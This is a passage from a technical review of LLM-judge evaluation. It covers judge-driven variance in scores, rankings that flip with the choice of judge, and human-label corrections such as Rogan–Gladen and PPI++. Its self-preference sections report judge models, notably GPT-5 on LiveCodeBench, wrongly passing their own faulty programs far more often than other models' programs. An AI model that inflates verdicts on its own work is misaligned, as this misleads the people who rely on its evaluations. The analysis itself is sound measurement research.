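The first three terms shrink as the benchmark grows. The last term doesn't depend on n or m, so with one judge it stays at V(judge) however many questions and responses there are. It disappears only when every judge on the panel is used.

For GPT-5.2's score on MT-Bench, with one response per question and one judge, the four terms are 0.008, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.339. The last is the judge term, which makes up about 96% of the total. Using ten responses per question instead of one would reduce the total by only about 2%.

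Those figures describe the uncertainty in one model's score, and much of it doesn't affect the ranking because a strict judge marks everyone down. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash itself gets 9.88 and GPT-5.2 gets 9.71. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, they get 8.20 and 8.67. Both scores fall by at least a point, which alone would leave the order unchanged. But Gemini loses 0.64 points more than GPT-5.2 does, and that turns a lead of 0.17 into a deficit of 0.47. (Each judge puts itself first here, a pattern that the next section examines.)

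To measure the effect on rankings, Zhu and colleagues used the average score from all five judges as the reference. They repeatedly picked one judge at random and had it score between 5 and 50 responses per question, sampled from the ten they had. On MT-Bench, the single judge's top model differed from the five-judge average's top model 49% to 51% of the time, regardless of how many responses the judge scored.

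Two of the five judges ranked a different model first than the panel did, even when they scored all the data, so a judge picked at random would choose the wrong winner 40% of the time even without sampling noise. The rest of the error probably comes mostly from the judge Qwen 2.5 7B, whose average scores for the five models all lay between 7.87 and 8.02, so close that its winner can change from sample to sample. On MindEval, only one of the five judges disagreed with the panel about first place, and the error rate stayed near 20%.

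The proposed remedy, CyclicJudge, rotates the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses. This costs no more judge calls than using one judge throughout. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, these were the results:

| Who judges | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each response | 33% |
| All five judges score the same response | 27% |
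| The judges take turns, one response each | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, the error rate for rotation fell to 0.2%. Rotation beats having all five judges score the same response because its five calls cover five different responses, but the model being tested has to write all five. A benchmark with only one response per question can instead rotate judges from question to question, as long as the questions are in random order.

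"Wrong" here means different from the panel, so these figures leave out any error that all five judges share.

The formula works for any numerical score, including the share of criteria met. The judge term may be a different size for yes/no verdicts, because graded marks let each judge use the scale differently. In Ayyagari's MT-Bench runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average mark of 9.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same responses an average of 7.64. Yes/no verdicts leave less room for such differences, but the CFBench experiment shows that they don't remove them.

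### Rankings on rubric benchmarks

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared graded and yes/no judging. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 judged 16 models' responses to 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When they gave each response a single mark from 1 to 10, the judges' rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, but the two judges that differed most put only seven models in the same position. When they gave yes/no verdicts on 12,920 criteria, the average correlation was 0.998. Changing the judge then moved at most two models, which must have been neighbours trading places.

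Malaquias Junior and colleagues then removed about a third of the criteria, after which all three judges ranked the models in the same order. Their conclusion that any reasonable judge will produce the same ranking goes too far, because they chose which criteria to remove partly based on the same judges' verdicts on the same models. One filter, for example, dropped any criterion that the top two models failed and the bottom model passed. A fair test would apply the filtered rubrics to new models and new judges.

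The filtering also widened the average gap between models ranked next to each other by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points. Much of this increase comes from dividing by fewer criteria. Many of the removed criteria were ones that every model passed or every model failed, so removing them lowered the total without changing the difference in how many criteria two models passed. Dividing the same differences by the 8,408 remaining criteria instead of the original 12,920 would have widened the gaps by 54%.

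*Omni-Workspace* (2026), which tests assistants on office tasks, used Qwen3.7-Max as its original judge, then re-scored the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges agreed on the top three models. The published correlations are consistent with a ranking of 18 models in which any two judges disagree on the order of two to four of the 153 pairs. Programs check some of the requirements, so changing the judge doesn't affect that part of the score.

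Agreement was much weaker on *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for. Its labels are more subjective, and some have more than two options. In one category of cases, using Kimi K2.6 as the judge swapped two models in the middle of the ranking, but the top model stayed the same.

| Benchmark | Agreement on single verdicts | Spearman's ρ between rankings |
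|---|---|---|
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues, unfiltered | all three judges agree on 87.6% | 0.998 (average) |
| *Omni-Workspace* | 93–95% (kappa 0.87–0.91) | 0.990–0.996 |
| *ARE-bench* | 93% (two judges) | 0.93–0.96 |
| *ProactBench* | kappa 0.35–0.46 | 0.64–0.89 |

Rankings on the yes/no benchmarks changed little under a different judge, and most shifts were between models ranked next to each other. These comparisons average over many criteria and cover models of widely different ability, and none includes a check of the rankings against human labels.

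### HealthBench under different judges

Several groups have re-scored HealthBench or versions of it, mostly to check a particular conclusion. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) used three judges to choose a small model as the starting point for medical training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking led Llama 3.2 3B by 21 to 26 points across the judges, so any of the three would have led to the same choice.

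*JHealthBench-L* tests whether models score higher when its medical questions are adapted to Japan. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict as the first on 86.0% of the criteria for nine models (kappa 0.72). The average gain from the adaptation was 0.035 with one judge and 0.036 with the other, because the disagreements affected both versions of the questions about equally and cancelled out when one score was subtracted from the other.

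Differences between judges did not cancel out in comparisons of two single responses. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 inserted errors into medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, and three judges scored the answers with HealthBench's criteria. All three judges agreed on which answer scored higher, or that the two tied, for only 37.7% of the pairs. For 8.8%, one judge favoured the first answer, another favoured the second and the third scored them equally. *When Rubrics Fail* notes that one borderline criterion is enough to turn a tie into a win or a loss. A benchmark averages such differences over thousands of responses, but in GRPO training a single borderline verdict can decide which response is reinforced.

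## Judges scoring their own models' responses

In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each gave its own responses the higher average score. That alone doesn't show bias, because a model may write better responses than its rival, and a lenient judge may overrate every model, including itself. *Self-preference* is the extra score that remains after accounting for response quality and the judge's general leniency. Because it depends on which model wrote the response, it can make the worse of two models rank higher.

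Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured judges' bias toward their own models' responses on yes/no criteria. Twelve models from five families responded to the same prompts, and each model then judged all twelve sets of responses, one criterion at a time. Code supplies the reference labels on two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the judge had to decide whether a program passes each of 5,685 tests for 177 problems.

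Their measure compares two false-positive rates of the same judge:

self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on its own responses / average false-positive rate on unrelated models' responses

"Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family. A judge that credits 30% of the unmet criteria in its own responses and 20% of those in other models' responses has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone has a ratio of 1. These are the results, with 95% intervals:

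| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
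| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
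| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

### Criteria that code can check

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are statistically significant. Some of the counts are very small. GPT-5's responses failed only 32 criteria, and GPT-5 as a judge wrongly marked 7 of them as met. It would have marked about 5 as met if it had made this error at the same rate as it does with unrelated models' responses.

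The ratio also can't rise far above 1 for very lenient judges. Gemma 3 4B marked as met 141 of the 143 criteria its own responses failed and 95.8% of those that unrelated models' responses failed, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04. Its overall accuracy was still 89%, because the responses met most criteria.

On LiveCodeBench, eight judges wrongly pass failed tests at a significantly higher rate for their own programs than for unrelated models' programs. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38.0%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of 20. These false positives raise GPT-5's fraction-satisfied score by only 2.3 points because its programs failed so few tests. At a false-positive rate of 1.9%, the increase would have been 0.1 points.

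The intervals are probably too narrow because Pombal and colleagues resampled verdicts one by one, even though a single overlooked bug can cause many wrong verdicts on the same program.

### Harder to judge, or favoured?

GPT-5's programs passed 94% of their tests, so the bugs that remained may have been unusually hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues used the average accuracy of all twelve judges on a response as a measure of how easy it is to judge. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which that average was below 70%, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. They then recalculated the ratios within groups of similar difficulty:

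| Average accuracy of the judges | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 13.74 (9.94–19.29) | 1.13 (0.59–1.84) | 1.86 (1.56–2.14) |
| 60–70% | 14.66 (8.94–21.48) | 1.98 (0.83–3.24) | 1.33 (1.11–1.60) |
| 70–80% | 7.36 (1.50–15.55) | 3.98 (1.48–7.33) | 2.06 (1.45–2.89) |
| 80–90% | 0 | 7.35 (1.34–21.10) | 2.76 (0.89–5.22) |

Difficulty alone would give ratios of about 1 in every row. GPT-5's ratios are far higher in every row except the last, where it credited none of the roughly 70 tests that its most obviously faulty programs failed. Another check used only tests that both GPT-5's programs and one other model's had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own programs 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's.

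Neither check proves that authorship itself matters. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way while judging, so its own bug looks correct to it. This explanation fits well with gpt-oss-120b's ratio of 8.95 for programs by GPT-5, the other OpenAI model, which was higher than the 5.97 for its own. A repeated mistake affects a benchmark score just as favouritism does, but hiding the author's name can't fix it.

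*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) raises a related objection to older studies in which judges chose between two responses. Judges are often unsure about questions they got wrong themselves, and may then vote for a bad answer whoever wrote it. To measure this effect, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. About half of the earlier findings were no longer significant against this baseline. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had given its own inferior responses an average 43.5% chance of being better, only 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior responses. Pombal and colleagues' test on jointly failed criteria is a similar control, and GPT-5's ratio still indicated self-preference in that test.

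### Scores on HealthBench

HealthBench has no code to check whether responses meet its criteria, and some criteria describe faults. The ratio for HealthBench therefore counts verdicts that are too favourable to the response, including those where the judge overlooks a fault. The ratio is significantly above 1 for six judges and significantly below 1 for four, including both Llama models.

To see how much this affects scores, Pombal and colleagues calculated a centred difference for each judge and model:

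centred difference = (judge's score − reference score) − the judge's average difference over all twelve models

The last term removes a judge's general strictness or leniency. Relative to the reference, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points out of 100 higher than it usually scored responses (95% interval 4.1 to 5.2), and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher (10.3 to 11.6). Subtracting a judge's centred difference for one model from its centred difference for another shows how far the judge distorts the gap between their scores. GPT-5's centred difference was −2.6 for Gemma 3 27B and +2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it widened its own lead by 7.3 points over Gemma 3 27B and 2.6 points over Claude Sonnet 4.5.

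GPT-5 was already first on the reference scores, 8 points ahead of the next model, so its bonus didn't change its rank. With Gemma 3 4B as the judge, the order changes a lot. Adding its centred differences to the reference scores moves Gemma 3 4B from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5, which drops to fourth. But Gemma 3 4B matched the reference on only 71% of criteria, so it would be a poor choice of judge.

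Unless the criteria's weights differ a great deal, most of GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus must come from marking met criteria as failed less often in its own responses. The ratio doesn't measure that error. False positives don't explain the bonus, because GPT-5 gave 998 on its own responses and an average of 1,075 on each unrelated model's. Its false-positive rate was higher on its own responses, but they failed fewer criteria. Llama 4 Scout shows the same mismatch between the two measures, as it has a ratio of 0.80 but gave itself 2.6 points more than its usual deviation.

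### A reference made of models

The reference labels on HealthBench are the majority vote of five models, one from each family, rather than doctors' verdicts. This could bias the estimate in either direction.

The vote includes gpt-oss-120b, which may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. When both models give the same undeserved credit, the reference may count GPT-5's verdict as correct. Leaving the judge's own family out of the vote raises GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26, but hardly changes the other ratios.

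Part of the bonus GPT-5 gives its own responses may be deserved, however, because GPT-5 may sometimes be right when the majority is wrong. In a test against physicians' labels, it scored 0.64 on a balanced F1 measure, within the 0.61 to 0.68 range of the four reference models with published figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from another company, also gave GPT-5 1.9 points more than its usual deviation. Physicians' labels wouldn't settle every case either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that no physician labelled the same case twice, so lasting differences of opinion can't be separated from momentary inconsistency.

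The preference was smaller where experts supplied the labels. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals labelled responses by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The paper reports how far each judge's pass rate differed from the experts' on each model's responses. Relative to its average error on the other two models' responses, o3 at medium reasoning effort favoured its own by 1.9 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 0.9 and Grok 4 by 0.2. Three judges are too few to show how large the preference usually is.

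### Models A and B again

In the earlier example, the false-positive rate is 20% for the better model, A, and model B overtakes A once the rate for B passes about 27%. Suppose B is also the judge. A ratio of 1.30 raises B's rate to 26%, which leaves A just ahead. A ratio of 1.54, GPT-5's on HealthBench, raises it to 30.8%, and B leads with 80.9% to A's 80.0%.

This example illustrates the mechanism and doesn't measure any real leaderboard. GPT-5's actual rates on HealthBench were much lower, 5.4% for unrelated models and 8.3% for itself. At those rates, the same ratio would give B only 0.6 extra points, and A would stay ahead. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the rate it multiplies.

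### Which criteria are most affected

Pombal and colleagues also ran a regression on 400 HealthBench conversations to find which criteria increase self-preference. It estimates how much more the odds of a too-favourable verdict rise for some criteria than for others when the judge wrote the response.

| Type of criterion | Extra multiplication of the odds for the judge's own response | 95% interval |
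|---|---|---|
| Communication theme | 6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Criteria that describe a fault | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |

HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they test. Criteria about communication quality showed no increase over those about accuracy, but the estimate for communication is too uncertain to say much about the size of the effect. The length of a criterion made no clear difference.

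More reasoning didn't reduce the judge's bias toward its own model on IFEval. With reasoning set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. It made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them benefited its own model.

### Studies since April 2026

Later studies mostly use graded scores, rankings or choices between responses, so they test the broader idea rather than repeat the experiment. The largest effect among them was in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinicians' questions, and each model ranked all eight answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places, or 1.26 without a rubric. Showing judges which model wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly,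 from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions.

Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective remedy. However, their rubric scored five broad qualities from 0 to 5, and the judges' rankings didn't have to follow it. Their physician review was also incomplete, so they could compare the judges only with each other.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a single criterion. Eleven models that read images graded one another's answers against a reference answer. After adjustment for ability and leniency, every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model.

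Judges can prefer responses from their own model family even when they are never given their own responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families supported responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other models mostly measures response quality. That comparison made Qwen, the strongest family, look very biased and Yi, the weakest, look almost unbiased, although their corrected preferences were the same size. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to the judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

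By contrast, the scores in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) show no family preference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded exam answers with a rubric that included the official answer where one existed. Luna gave its own answers 87.4% and Sonnet's 88.6%, while Sonnet gave Luna's answers 86.1% and its own 86.4%. However, the test had only 24 questions, and Lin doesn't rule the bias out.

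*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model in data from an earlier experiment. It also cites a study in which 20 judges compared equally good responses; eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges gave scores from 1 to 7. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that their self-preference disappeared on three of four qualities after controls, although labelling a text as the judge's own shifted its scores. Self-preference varied in size and direction across these results, so it needs to be measured for each judge and task.

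### What a panel fixes and what it leaves

Averaging scores from five judges reduces a 4.6-point bonus that one judge gives its own model to 0.9 points. Pombal and colleagues instead tested a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the vote lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.15 to 4.18 (3.64 to 4.69) and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, it did not significantly change any judge's ratio.

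GPT-5's own vote can't account for the remaining 4.18 alone, because a false positive needs at least three of the five votes. Other judges must have missed the same bugs, which is a known limit of panels whose judges make correlated errors. The panel also marked failed tests as passed about half as often for Llama 4 Maverick's programs as for unrelated models' programs (a ratio of 0.48), so its false-positive rate still depended on which model wrote the program.

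Pombal and colleagues say that including accurate judges contributes most to the improvement, but their regression doesn't show this. Its outcome is the average of the judges' individual ratios, which rises with accuracy, rather than the ratio of their joint vote.

The choice of judges also matters because a model may get a bonus over other models if the panel includes a judge from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. Excluding each model's own judge removes the direct bonus, but different judges then score different models, and differences in their strictness can affect the ranking unless someone corrects for them.

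In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored nine models' work on scientific requests from 0 to 10, and two of the judges were among the nine models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues therefore describe the top of the ranking as unresolved.

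## Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

If people label a sample of a judge's verdicts, evaluators can estimate how often the judge errs and remove the average effect of those errors from a score. The correction doesn't show which of the unlabelled verdicts are wrong.

### Solving for the true score

The simplest correction takes the formula for the observed score p and solves it for the true score θ:

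θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. The judge in the running example has a specificity of 0.80 and a J of 0.75. Model A's observed 80.0% becomes (0.800 − 0.20)/0.75, or 80%, and model B's 78.5% becomes (0.785 − 0.20)/0.75, or 78%, which restores the true gap of 2 points.

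In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity from the met criteria in the labelled sample and specificity from the unmet ones. Dividing by J then magnifies errors in these estimates and in the observed score. A 1-point error in the observed score becomes a 1.3-point error in the corrected score when J is 0.75, and an error of more than 8 points when J is 0.12, GPT-4o's value on RubricEval's harder cases.

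With few human labels, correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The formula also fails when the wrong quantity is entered. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used the judges' accuracies instead of the share of yes verdicts, and 30 of its 35 corrected values came out above 100%. With that input, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case gets a "corrected" accuracy of exactly 100%, so values near or above 100% are to be expected.

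### An interval with two sources of error

A corrected score is uncertain because the benchmark contains a limited number of verdicts and because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine the two. For n verdicts on the benchmark, and a separate labelled sample with m₀ unmet and m₁ met criteria, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

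Suppose model A has 1,000 verdicts and the labelled sample contains 100 criteria of each kind. The corrected score's 95% interval is then 80% ± 6.0 points, compared with ± 2.5 for the uncorrected score. Running the judge on unlimited further responses would narrow the corrected interval only to ± 5.0, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the counts behind each error-rate estimate, so that a judge that made no mistakes on 20 labelled cases isn't treated as perfect.

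They also propose a way to divide the labelling budget. A pilot sample, for example ten met and ten unmet criteria, gives rough error rates. The remaining labels bring the sample close to this ratio:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

For model A, the ratio of unmet to met criteria is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or one unmet criterion for every two met ones. Using this ratio for 200 labels narrows the interval from ± 6.0 to about ± 5.7 points. Labellers can't tell whether a criterion is met until they label it, so reaching a target ratio may mean labelling extra cases or drawing on an older labelled set.

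Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They tested 21 true scores between 0% and 100%, with 10,000 runs per score and 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels per run. At all but a few true scores, the usual interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true score. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true score, and the adaptive split made this interval narrower.

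The correction did not always improve rankings. Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, to rank six models by win rate. They compared the result with the order from the human votes, and repeated the test for 100 random splits of the comparisons into labelled and unlabelled sets.

| Judge | Share labelled | Uncorrected ranking fully right | Corrected ranking fully right |
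|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's uncorrected order was already mostly right, so with few labels the correction mainly added noise.

Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise score than using them to correct the judge's verdicts. In the example, labelling 200 random responses from model A would give an interval of ± 5.5 points, compared with ± 5.9 when the same labels are used to correct 1,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited verdicts, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both for the correction to be more precise, and that this advantage disappears when the true score is very high or very low. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough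 for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to learn about the judge. If they come from the model being scored, they also say something directly about that model. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information, and its refinement PPI++ chooses how much weight the judge gets. For one model, it works like this:

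1. The judge gives verdicts on all the responses.
2. People label a random sample of those verdicts. Write y for the share of criteria they find met.
3. The evaluator calculates the share the judge credited in that sample, q, and in the unlabelled rest, p.
4. The estimate is y + λ(p − q), where λ is the weight on the judge.

Suppose people find that 154 of 200 sampled criteria are met, or 77%. The judge credits 155 of the same 200, or 77.5%, and 80% of the other 1,000. Its rate is 2.5 points lower on the sample than on the rest, so the human figure is probably a little low. With a λ of 0.625, the correction adds 0.625 × 2.5, or about 1.6 points, which brings the estimate to 78.6%. If the judge is equally lenient on the sample and the rest, its leniency doesn't affect the correction, because it cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

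A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 is ordinary PPI. With n unlabelled and m labelled verdicts, the value with the smallest variance is

λ = [n/(n + m)] × J × θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)]

In practice, the evaluator estimates λ from the data. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead divides by J, which is then close to zero.

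For model A, with 200 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts, the formulas give these intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 5.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 5.5 points |
| PPI | ± 4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.0 points |

In a January 2026 comparison of correction methods, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also show that no other standard estimator of this kind beats PPI++ on yes/no verdicts.

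The simulations used 2,000 cases, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and true scores ranged from 10% to 90%. The corrected 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time, except that Rogan–Gladen intervals did so more often when labels were few and the judge was weak, which suggests they were wider than necessary. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

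Chen and colleagues also estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the comparisons labelled. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range. The judges were weak, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide for that many human labels alone. So the judges added little or nothing, and PPI++ did better mostly because it kept them from making the interval much wider.

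Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a judge contributes. If r is the correlation between verdicts and human labels, and N is the total number of cases, m labels are worth

m / [1 − r² × (1 − m/N)]

labels without a judge. In the example r² is 0.56, so 200 labels are worth 376. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4, which for yes/no verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and not worth it below 0.2. A high kappa doesn't remove the need for correction. At a kappa of 0.81, tests on uncorrected yes/no verdicts still found a difference that didn't exist in about 37% of simulated comparisons.

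### One labelled sample for every model

The judge's error rates can be measured once and applied to every model on the leaderboard only if they are the same for all the models. Measuring them once saves the expense of labelling a new sample for each model.

In the earlier reversal, the judge wrongly credited 20% of A's unmet criteria and 30% of B's, and B scored 80.7%. If the labelled sample has the 20% rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes B's score to (0.807 − 0.20)/0.75, or 80.9%. A's score stays at 80.0%, so B still leads, by slightly more than before. With B's own specificity of 0.70, J is 0.65 and the correction gives B's true score, (0.807 − 0.30)/0.65, or 78%.

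Rogan–Gladen subtracts the same number from every model's score and divides by the same J, so the models stay in the same order as long as the estimated J is positive. A shared sample can therefore correct the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them, but not the ranking, however many labels it contains.

Fiedler derives the size of the error. When a model's score is corrected with error rates from another sample, it is off by

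[θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

For B this is 0.22 × 0.10/0.75, or 2.9 points. PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem, because using another model's labels requires setting λ to 1/J, and Fiedler shows that this makes it equivalent to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler compared the methods on the same multiple-choice questions that produced the 4.8-point reversal in biology. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared version took its labels only from Qwen 2.5 7B's responses, as if Gemma 3 12B were a newcomer with no labelling budget. These are the estimated leads of Gemma 3 in points, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

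| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, own labels, twice as many in total | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, own labels, same total | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, own labels, twice as many in total | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

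In both subjects, the shared correction moved the estimate further from the true value and gave an interval that excluded that value. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated the lead. The judge's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.18, so PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 apparently did better on those than on the rest.

Model-specific labels did better in Fiedler's simulations. With two models 5 points apart, the coverage of PPI++ intervals stayed close to 95% whether the judge's J was high or low, and whether or not it differed between the models. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction got worse as the difference in J grew. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected scores were further from the truth than the uncorrected ones.

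### When sharing is justified

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share a correction, but sharing one can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the difference in J was −0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.08, yet the shared correction gave the worst result in the table.

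The check also takes many labels. Distinguishing A's specificity of 0.80 from B's 0.70 at the usual 95% threshold takes about 140 unmet criteria for each model. Only about a fifth of their criteria are unmet, so evaluators would need to label roughly 700 randomly chosen criteria per model, which is more than sharing was supposed to save. Sharing makes more sense when evaluators have already established that a judge's error rates are similar across a group of models and want to score those models again on new prompts.

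Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of met criteria from the benchmark, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. When Lee and colleagues held the true score at 50% and varied the share of met cases in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased but PPI did not.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a comparison with its own method, which maps a judge's graded scores to human labels. When 30% or 70% of the labelled cases were positive instead of the benchmark's 51%, that method's estimates were off by about 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points. When the labelled sample matched the benchmark, however, the method's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice for an old or deliberately balanced set of labels,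 and PPI++ is better for a fresh random sample.

### What labels for each model cost

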